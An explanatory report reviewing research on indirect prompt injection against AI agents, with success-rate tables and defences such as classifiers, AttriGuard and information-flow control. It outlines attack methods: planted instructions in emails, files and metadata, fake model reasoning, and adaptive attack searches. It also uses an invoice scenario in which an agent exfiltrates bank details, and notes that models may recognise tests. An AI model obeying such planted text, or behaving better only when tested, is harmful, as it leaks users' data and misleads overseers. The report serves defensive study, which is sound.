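Zhao and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own machine and can use their files and accounts. They installed it on a rented server and gave it working test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They then planted instructions in places such as emails, a local text file, group chats and public web pages.

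Two of the attacker's five goals were to steal data, either by finding wallet details in local files and emailing them out or by sending an outsider a summary of recent private emails. The other three were to turn off the firewall, run an unknown program or transfer cryptocurrency. For emails and local files, the researchers combined each goal with ten ways of presenting it, such as putting the malicious request at the end of an ordinary checklist or inventing a series of approvals.

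Across 169 cases per model, the attacks' success rate ranged from 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But every model failed all 15 group-chat cases, because OpenClaw labelled messages from other group members as coming from the user. Those cases account for 15 of Claude's 18 failures. The results for emails and local files are more relevant to an emailed document.

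| Model | Email (50 cases) | Local file (50 cases) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 30% | 21% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 34% | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 28% |

The results varied by model and by type of content. Four of the five models failed more often with the local file than with email. The file was a to-do list for handing over work, and the user had asked the agent to inspect it. An agent may be more likely to act on a to-do list than on an email, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

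Claude's 0% for local files comes from 50 attempts, as Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs. Such attacks could still work on it occasionally. If the true success rate were 1% and the attempts were independent, an agent would have a 61% chance of resisting all 50 (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). An attacker who made 100 attempts against that same agent would be more likely than not to succeed at least once.

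Attacks succeeded more often in a larger test. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and two related agents with five models. They used the real agent software but simulated the Google services it connected to. In 100 of the 406 tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file, email or document that contained planted instructions.

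The success rate on these document tasks ranged from 17% to 73%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 17% on two of the agents and 23% on the third. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, at 73% on an agent with extra security features. The same features lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 61% to 26% but were associated with an increase from 58% to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A result for one combination of model and agent may therefore not apply to another.

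Only one of the five categories of document task involved stealing credentials, so these rates don't all measure theft. In the other four, an attack counted as successful if it changed a decision, an action or some detail of the task. For example, the planted text might make the agent report an acceptance when the document called for a rejection.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed 17% of Niu and colleagues' document tasks on OpenClaw but none of the local-file cases in *LivePI*. This may be because changing a verdict is much closer to the work the user requested than turning off a firewall is to inspecting a to-do list.

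### Can a model pass the benchmark and still be vulnerable?

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, tested this by rewriting attacks that a model had already resisted. They took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that many later tests build on, and paired each with an attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, completed all 40 tasks and resisted every attack.

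The researchers then had another model rewrite the cases so that each attack took effect only under a stated condition, concerned the same subject as the user's task, and changed the content of an action the user had requested without adding a new one. In their example of the last property, an invoice for $500 contains a planted instruction to report a total of $50, so the agent produces the summary the user asked for but gives the wrong total.

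Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in seven of the 40 rewritten cases (17.5%). The rewriting could alter the user's task as well as the attack, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. It still shows that a score of 0% may apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues also examined nine existing benchmarks. They sorted attacks by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the planted text is hidden and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Of the 144 ways to combine two of these properties, 19 did not appear in any of the benchmarks, and adding thousands of attacks similar to the existing ones would not fill those gaps.

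One of their constructed examples resembles the invoice attack. A user asks an assistant to read an email and summarise the coming week's responsibilities, but the email also contains an instruction to send a salary spreadsheet to an outsider. In another version, the attacker uses an attached image's metadata to hide an instruction to save a rule for later. These examples illustrate the categories and do not provide success rates.

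### Does it matter when the agent reads the planted text?

An agent may use several tools before it finishes a task. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether an attack works better in the first tool's result or a later one. The study used 20 office scenarios that the agent could each complete with three tool calls. In each trial, Rashidi added a malicious instruction to the result of one tool call.

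With GPT-4o-mini, an old and small OpenAI model, the success rate fell from 60% at the first position to zero at the fourth, mainly because the agent often finished before it reached the planted text. The counts below come from Rashidi's breakdown of the outcomes.

| Position of the planted text | Trials in which the agent got that far | Trials in which it obeyed | Success rate over all 20 trials |
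|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Among the trials that got far enough, the agent obeyed in 12 of 18 at the first position and four of seven at the second. These numbers are too small to show whether the model itself became more resistant later in a task. The fourth and fifth positions also came after the three calls each task needed.

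File-stealing attacks did not follow the overall pattern. Of the four scenarios of this type, the attack worked in two at the first position, three at the second and one at the third. Wording may also have mattered. Success rates for attacks on the first result ranged from 25% to 75% across Rashidi's wordings, but with only 20 trials per wording, none of those differences was statistically significant.

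In the invoice attack, the clerk asks the assistant to read new invoices, so the assistant would probably read the planted text early. If an attack relies on a file that turns up late in a search, the assistant is more likely to stop before reading it. That risk is lower with a tool such as Deep Research, which may read for half an hour.

Rashidi suggests cleaning the first tool result because 67% of the successful attacks occurred there. That figure supports the suggestion only if each position was tested equally often. An attacker who knew that the software cleaned only the first result would target the second.

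Rashidi also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, and the attack failed at every position. The model resisted some of the instructions, but it also made fewer tool calls and so did not always encounter them. A cautious agent can therefore score well on security partly because it does less of the work.

### What do the AI companies' own tests show?

OpenAI's recent models have improved quickly on its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, and 2.94% on GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

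OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to both train and test GPT-6 Astra, so the model may have become especially good at resisting that style of attack. The system card also includes a test by Gray Swan, an outside company that develops AI security tests, using 1,810 attacks collected from public competitions. The estimated chance that an attacker would succeed in at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

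These results are less reassuring than the 0.21% rate alone. If each attempt succeeds 0.21% of the time, the chance that at least one of fifteen succeeds is at most 15 × 0.21% ≈ 3.2%. In Gray Swan's test that chance was 8.5%, so its attacks must have succeeded more often per attempt than GPT-Red's. The tasks also differed, but part of the improvement may be specific to attacks like GPT-Red's.

A determined attacker could also succeed more often than Gray Swan's figure suggests. Gray Swan used a fixed set of attacks from competitions held before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so nobody had adjusted them after seeing this model's refusals.

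| Model | Test | What the rate covers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Anthropic, computer use | One attempt | 17.8% |
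| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Anthropic, computer use | By the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Anthropic, computer use | By the 200th attempt | 57.1% |

The table does not show that OpenAI's models are safer than Anthropic's, because Claude Opus 4.6 came out seven months before GPT-6 Astra and the companies used different attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the emails and local files in *LivePI*, which tested the models on the same cases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 21% of those cases, but all three models are now several releases old.

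Even for a single model, the result depends heavily on the test. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's test of attacks through connectors but 0.910 on its test of function calling. OpenAI later dropped both tests because recent models did too well on them for the results to be useful. The connector test seems closest to the attacks on company files, but the same model had a 27.0% result in Gray Swan's test.

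Test results may also become harder to trust as models get better at recognising tests. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it resists attacks in an office.

A low success rate can still matter to a large company. If an attacker sent 1,000 emails and each had a 0.21% chance of fooling the model, the chance of at least one success would be about 88%, assuming independence. That figure is too high if the emails are all copies of one message, because they would tend to succeed or fail together. To leak anything, the model would also have to read the emails, find something valuable and have a way to send it out.

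At least one published success rate covers a longer attack chain against a real product. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent with OpenAI's cooperation, combining two conventional software flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the full chain worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

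### Have criminals stolen company files this way?

EchoLeak, AgentFlayer, GeminiJack, ShadowLeak and ReLeak were all demonstrations by security researchers. OpenAI also demonstrated an attack in which a planted email made the Atlas agent send the user's resignation to their CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's automated attacker found it. After a security update, the agent detected the planted instructions and asked the user what to do.

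There is also evidence of malicious use outside the laboratory. Google scanned the public web for planted instructions and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint has described ten such payloads. Evidence from August 2026 suggests that criminals are building tools for these attacks.

None of this shows that anyone lost files. A web page can contain malicious instructions that no agent reads or obeys, and a criminal can build a tool that doesn't work. The 32% increase could also represent only a few more cases if there were few to begin with. But a scan of the public web can't find instructions in private emails or shared company documents, where the attacks described here usually start.

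Attackers have used malicious add-ons against AI agents more visibly than emailed documents. Niu and colleagues cite more than 1,184 malicious add-ons, called Skills, found in OpenClaw's official marketplace. Skills give an agent new instructions and sometimes new code. So attackers already target people who use agents, but a user or agent has to install a Skill, while anyone can send an email.

As of early December 2026, there was no public, confirmed case of criminals stealing files with the complete attack, in which a planted document makes an AI agent search cloud storage and send what it finds to the attacker's server. The companies that disclosed or fixed EchoLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak reported no known victims.

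A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because these attacks leave few signs for the victim to notice. The agent's search looks like the employee's own, and the data may leave through a trusted site, as in EchoLeak, or through the vendor's servers, as in ShadowLeak. Even an employee who noticed a broken image would have little reason to report it.

The vendor may have better records, but it has to keep them for long enough and know what to look for. A company that discovers a theft may blame the wrong cause. If an attacker steals an API key from a shared drive and uses it a month later, investigators will see a login with a valid key and may never trace it to a document that an assistant read. Companies that find the cause don't always make it public.

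The lack of public cases is stronger evidence that thefts are rare if each theft is likely to become public. For a rough calculation, suppose each theft has a 10% chance of being discovered, traced to an assistant and made public, independently of the others. Ten thefts would then have a 35% chance of producing no public case (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a hundred would almost certainly produce at least one. If the chance is only 1%, however, a hundred thefts would still have about a 37% chance of producing none.

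## Why is the attack hard to see when each step is checked separately?

Suppose the supplier's invoice works as the attacker intended. The accounts clerk asks her AI agent to match new invoices to purchase orders. The agent does so, but also finds a contract and the company's bank details and emails them to an outside address. Afterwards, someone in IT reviews the records of five security tools.

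| Tool | What it recorded | Why it raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | An email from outside with a PDF attached | The PDF contains text and no malicious program |
| Injection classifier | A low risk score for the invoice | The hidden text reads like a payment procedure |
| Storage log | The clerk's account searched for two files and opened them | She has permission to open both |
| Data-loss filter, which checks outgoing messages for sensitive content | A message with account numbers, sent to an outside address | Accounts staff often send payment details to suppliers |
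| Network log | An encrypted connection to the company's usual cloud provider | Every use of the assistant creates one |

A stricter data-loss filter could hold every message that contains account numbers, but it would also hold the clerk's legitimate ones. If the data had left from the vendor's servers, as in ShadowLeak, the company's network log would not show the theft.

Suppose a week later the clerk asks the assistant to send the same two files to the company's new outside auditor. The storage log, data-loss filter and network log would contain the same kinds of entry as they did for the attack. The recipient's address would be different, but the company may never have written to either one. A rule that uses only these entries has to flag both transfers or neither.

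The two cases differ in who asked for the files. In the theft, an outsider's text caused the agent to open an insider's files and send them out. In both cases, the storage log shows that the clerk's account opened the files, and no other record shows where the request came from. This is why *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* treats prompt injection as a problem of authorization, not of content.

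David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes, along with its tool calls. An investigator with such a log could find the invoice's hidden text and see that the agent searched for bank details soon after reading it. But the investigator would need a reason to look, and the log wouldn't show whether the text caused the search.

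Labelling each piece of text with its source would help, but the labels can be wrong. *Adaptive Evaluation* points out that most labelling schemes treat whatever the user types as trusted. If the clerk pastes part of the invoice into the chat, the software will label the attacker's words as hers.

A monitoring tool could instead look for a suspicious sequence, in which an agent reads an outsider's document, opens a confidential file and then sends a message out. But much of the clerk's normal work follows the same sequence, such as when she reads a supplier's invoice, looks up the purchase order and replies to the supplier.

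### Why an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms

Even a very good filter has trouble with rare events. Suppose a company's assistant reads one million documents and ten of them are malicious. An injection classifier catches 99% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The expected numbers of alerts are

true alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

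so the chance that any given alert is real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, checking them all takes about 168 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, to find ten documents. By then the analyst may have dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row, and a real one that looks like a payment procedure would be easy to dismiss too.

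For half of the alerts to be real attacks, the company would need to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 100,000. It could set the classifier to flag only the most suspicious documents, but the classifier would then miss more attacks, especially those written to look like office work.

The company could also have the software withhold flagged documents automatically, without anyone investigating. Losing one harmless document in a thousand may be acceptable, but harmless documents are most likely to resemble an attack when they contain instructions, as procedures and requests from colleagues do. The assistant often needs these documents to do its job.

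The 99% figure is also only as reliable as the test that produced it. An attacker who tests versions of an invoice on the classifier beforehand will send one that gets through.

### Filters, markings and ranked instructions

Developers have three main ways to make a model less likely to obey planted text.

Many injection classifiers are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. The classifier scores each text, and the software removes or blocks any that score above a threshold.

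Marking shows the main model which text is data. For example, the software might put a document between special symbols and tell the model not to obey anything inside them. Microsoft's version is called Spotlighting. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the document so the model is less likely to lose track of it.

Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy. The operator's system prompt comes first, then the developer's instructions, the user's messages and finally tool results. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

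The ranking is easy to apply when a document contains an instruction to ignore the user, but harder when the document presents sending an email as a necessary step in the user's own task, because the model may not detect any conflict.

### The attacker moves second

Developers had often tested these defences with fixed collections of known attacks, and many reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and two were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers.

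To test the agents, the researchers used a search program. A language model wrote several versions of the planted text, and the program tried each one on the defended agent. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program returned the best attempts to the first model to improve. The program could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. When there was a classifier, the attacker also received its score.

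The table gives the results for two of the models. The fixed attack is a standard one from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks.

| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
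| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 29% of the adaptive ones. It also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, so its false alarms disrupted far more work than the 0.1% in the example above. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without added defences, but the search program's attacks succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios.

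Training on known attacks did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist planted text, 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search program attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%.

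The researchers conclude that marking and sandwiching made models no more robust. That holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the typical successful attack took 13 attempts without a defence and 14 with Spotlighting. But with GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The researchers note that results vary a lot between runs of the search, and they expect that a search with a larger budget would beat GPT-5 Mini too.

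These attackers could see the classifier's scores, and competition participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A criminal might lack this help, but can subscribe to the same assistant, set up a test mailbox and practise there. David C suggests that failed tool calls could reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack, but the victim would never see failures that happened in someone else's account.

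Later studies confirm that tests using fixed attacks understate the risk, though by varying amounts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the highest attack success rate against each defence, averaged across defences. On a small Qwen model, this average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the two averages differed by 11.5 percentage points.

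*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets despite nine combinations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary software that checked the model's answers before the user saw them. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check is easiest when the software knows exactly which secrets to look for. A company's contracts are harder to protect this way because an agent can summarise or encode them.

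### Why a model misjudges who is speaking

Ye and colleagues measured role confusion, in which planted text gains a user's authority because it sounds like something a user wrote. This confusion helps explain why these defences failed.

Planted text can also imitate the model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to act on it. In one test, researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The command alone worked in no more than 2% of attempts on most of the models. When they added fake reasoning in the model's style, it worked in 56–70% of attempts.

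The plausibility of the argument made little difference. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd reasons for complying worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when the researchers rewrote the same fake reasoning in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have treated the text as their own conclusions and so not checked it again.

Claiming to be the user also helped. The researchers wrote 212 introductions for the same command and attributed the text to the user in about a quarter of them. All those that scored in the top 5% for sounding like the user came from that quarter.

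Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist an attack. It might recognise that it is reading a document and treat any commands in it as information, or it might recognise the attack's wording from its training. The second way works on fixed tests, but an attacker can evade it by changing the wording, as the search program did.

Training a model to suspect requests to upload files may also make it refuse the same request from the user. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely on memorised attacks, though they did not probe the largest commercial models and inferred this from those models' behaviour.

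### Does better training help?

Nasr and colleagues argued that training against a fixed set of attacks fails, but they noted that in earlier research on image classifiers, training did bring meaningful improvements, though only when the attacks kept adapting during training. OpenAI's GPT-Red, an automated attacker that trains alongside the models it attacks, uses this approach. Wallace and colleagues report that it also discovered the fake-reasoning attack independently.

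OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also left some kinds of task out of training, including all agentic coding, and tested the model on those. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. It also resisted all the attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition. A model that had only memorised attacks would probably have done worse on unfamiliar tasks, so some of what GPT-5.6 learned seems to carry over to them. But Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

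Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested newer models at Google DeepMind with a stronger attacker. Sixteen AI agents worked in eight teams of two, sharing notes and the most promising attempts. The swarm could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. It tried to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records a blood pressure reading when the user wanted to book a tutor.

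| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |

The swarm in this table ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When the researchers ran it on one of the Flash models, it almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. Improvements that make a model harder to attack may therefore also make it a better attacker. Gemini 4 Argon was especially good at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task, much as Radware's email did with its fake lookup page.

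Stealing files might be harder than this test suggests. The unwanted tool calls were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them as dangerous. Google DeepMind also switched off the protections outside the model. A separate test kept those protections on and used harmful goals from AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in only six of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the least resistant of the four models, but it was a weaker version with only 25 attempts per scenario.

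### If the flaw can't be removed, are filters worth having?

David C doubts that anyone can remove the flaw completely, because classifiers, marking and instruction ranking all try to separate instructions from data in a technology that doesn't distinguish them. He advises companies to be wary of products that claim to "stop" it, and to avoid lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword the attack. He writes that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

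He recommends limiting what the system can do, but The Record notes that someone who proposed one such limit accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. David C says that marking can make attacks harder, and Nasr and colleagues call classifiers limited but useful because they block some unsophisticated attacks. Suppose a classifier stops 90% of planted documents and the model resists 95% of the rest. If the two are independent, 0.5% of documents succeed, compared with 5% without the classifier. A criminal who sends the same invoice to thousands of companies would lose about nine in ten successful attacks.

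The multiplication doesn't work against an attacker who has practised on both defences together, because the attacker can keep rewriting the invoice until it passes both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. A company can expect filters and better models to reduce the number of successful attacks, but it can't use the defences' test scores to estimate the risk from an attacker who targets it specifically.

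### Asking why the agent made a tool call

All these defences examine what a document says. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what causes the agent to propose an action. If the clerk's request prompted a file search, the agent should still run the search when the invoice's ability to instruct the agent is reduced. If the agent no longer runs it, the invoice probably caused the search.

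The researchers express this as the control effect of the outside text on a tool call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the text as written, and p₀(c) is the probability if the text could supply facts but not steer the agent. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of searching for purchase orders with the original invoice and a 90% chance with a version that can't steer it. The control effect, using natural logarithms, is about 0.05. If its chance of searching for bank details is 70% with the original and 1% with the other version, the control effect is about 4.2.

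Commercial models don't expose these probabilities, and nobody can remove a text's influence perfectly, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by running each step a second time.

In the invoice attack, the agent would read the invoice and propose two searches, one for purchase orders and one for bank details. AttriGuard would hold both searches and have another language model rewrite the invoice in up to three ways. The model turns code-like structures into plain sentences and changes commands into descriptions, so that an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it. At the strongest setting, it also weakens claims that an action is necessary.

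AttriGuard then has the agent choose its next step again, giving it the clerk's original request, the rewritten invoice, and the same record of its earlier actions. Without the same record, small differences between the two runs could add up until they had nothing to do with the invoice.

AttriGuard then compares the two sets of tool calls. It blocks a call if the second run didn't use that tool, and allows it if the second run used the same tool with the same inputs. If only the inputs differ, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. Both of the agent's searches use the same tool, so that model would have to decide whether looking for bank details is part of matching invoices to purchase orders. When AttriGuard blocks a call, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and carries on with the task.

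AttriGuard uses the rewritten invoice only for checking, and the agent still takes its figures from the original, because rewriting can lose details such as an exact amount. In the researchers' test with GPT-4.1-mini, having the agent always work from rewritten text lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 71% to 62%.

MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues beat, also runs the agent twice, but in the second run it replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. The attackers planted text that had no harmful effect when the task was a summary, and succeeded 95% of the time with a Llama model. AttriGuard keeps the user's request in both runs, so this trick should not work on it.

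### AttriGuard's results and costs

The researchers tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four kinds of fixed attack, and none of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL, a design that makes the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text, also stopped every attack. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL completed 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67% for AttriGuard and 58% for an agent with no defence. With Llama 3.3, AttriGuard completed 54% of ordinary tasks and the undefended agent completed 60%.

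The researchers also ran an adaptive attack based on the search program in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacker knew how each defence worked, saw which calls it blocked and had 200 attempts in each of 61 cases.

| Defence | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adaptive attack, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 56% |
| PromptArmor (a language model that removes planted instructions) | 30% | 41% |
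| MELON | 82% | Not tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Not tested | 25% |
| AttriGuard | 7% | 10% |

Some attacks were designed to make the rewriting model leave the planted text unchanged, but they failed. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not change AttriGuard's result with Gemini, while MELON's failure rate rose to 90%.

These are good results, but the test was small. AttriGuard's 7% is four successful attacks out of 61, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. The adaptive tests also used the strongest rewriting setting, while most of the other results come from the middle one. In the test with GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest setting lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 71% to 68%. No independent team has attacked AttriGuard with anything like Google DeepMind's swarm, and MELON also looked strong until outsiders tested it.

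Running everything twice makes the agent slower. The average time per task rose from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama. The Llama agent also used about twice as many tokens, which roughly doubles its running cost, not counting the extra models that rewrite and judge. CaMeL was slower still, at 165 and 105 seconds respectively.

### Where AttriGuard is likely to fail

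AttriGuard is more likely to block a legitimate call during a long task. If it had a 2% chance of wrongly blocking each call, a task with 18 calls would have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.30). On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can need that many calls, the Llama agent completed roughly 20% fewer tasks. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm suspicious calls instead of blocking them, but a user who sees frequent false alarms may start approving everything.

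The method cannot judge **delegated decisions**. If the clerk tells her assistant to complete the to-do list in a shared file, she has authorised whatever is on the list, so an attacker only has to add an item. The researchers removed such cases from AgentDojo before testing, along with attacks that need no tool call. The 0% result therefore does not cover these 62 of the 944 attack cases.

**Plausible extra steps** account for every successful adaptive attack, all of which aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker removed anything that sounded like a command and only mentioned that more information was available there. An agent looking for information might reasonably visit the site, so the call survived the second run.

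In ShadowLeak, the web address the agent visited contained an employee's details, though visiting a website may sound harmless. AttriGuard might detect the added details when it compares the two runs, but its judge could still accept them because the user had asked the agent to check every relevant source. Similarly, in the clerk's case, the judge might accept a search for the supplier's account number as a sensible check, because invoices often contain bank details.

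AttriGuard checks only tool calls, so the agent's answers reach the user unchecked. It might have stopped AgentFlayer and GeminiJack by blocking the extra search for files. But EchoLeak leaked data through an image in Copilot's answer, so AttriGuard would have had no tool call to block.

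## Can a system stop the leak even when the model is deceived?

AttriGuard uses language models to rewrite the planted text and to judge doubtful tool calls, so an attacker can try to deceive those models too. Other designs assume that the agent's model will sometimes obey the attacker. They use ordinary software to decide whether each call may run, based on where the data came from and where it is going.

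The main method is information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. The software labels every piece of data and checks the labels before the agent acts.

### Two labels and a rule

Each item gets an integrity label, which records whether its source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how the labels combine when an agent uses several items. The result is untrusted if any of the items was untrusted. Its permitted readers are the people who may read all of the items, so for items x and y with reader lists S(x) and S(y):

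S(x with y) = S(x) ∩ S(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who is not allowed to see them yet, has sent a separate email. Once the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may see what it writes: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. It therefore can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

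The agent's reply to Marco might not have mentioned sales. But no one can reliably tell which parts of a context window influenced a model's output, so the software assumes all of them did.

Before a call that sends data out, the software checks two conditions:

1. Everything that could have influenced the decision to make the call is trusted.
2. Every recipient is a permitted reader of the data.

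The strictest policy requires both. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages requires only one, and if both fail, the software asks the user whether to send the message. This lets people share things on purpose. The accounts clerk, for example, can ask her agent to send two files to the new outside auditor. The auditor is not yet a permitted reader, but the agent has read only her request, so the software can treat the sharing as her decision. This request and the theft would look the same in the storage log, but their integrity labels differ.

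### The invoice, call by call

Suppose the clerk's agent works as before, except that software tracks the labels. The finance team, which includes the clerk, can read the purchase orders, contracts and bank details.

| Step | Decision | Integrity of the context afterwards | Permitted readers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk makes her request | None needed | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads the invoice | Allowed | Untrusted | The clerk and the sender |
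| It searches for purchase orders | Allowed | Untrusted | The clerk |
| It searches for contracts and bank details, as the invoice asks | Allowed | Untrusted | The clerk |
| It emails them to the outside address | Blocked | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last call fails both conditions, so either policy stops it, even though the invoice has completely deceived the model by then and the stolen files are in its context window. Better wording would not help the attacker, and neither would encoding the data as in ShadowLeak, because the encoded text gets the same labels.

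The policy allows the malicious search because searching the company's own storage sends no data outside the company. But it has to treat a web search as an outbound call, because the query itself leaves the company.

The policy also has to cover the agent's answers. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless in their basic version and check only tool calls, so that version would have let EchoLeak's image through. They say the software can also check answers, and Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. An answer containing both internal data and such a link would then fail the check.

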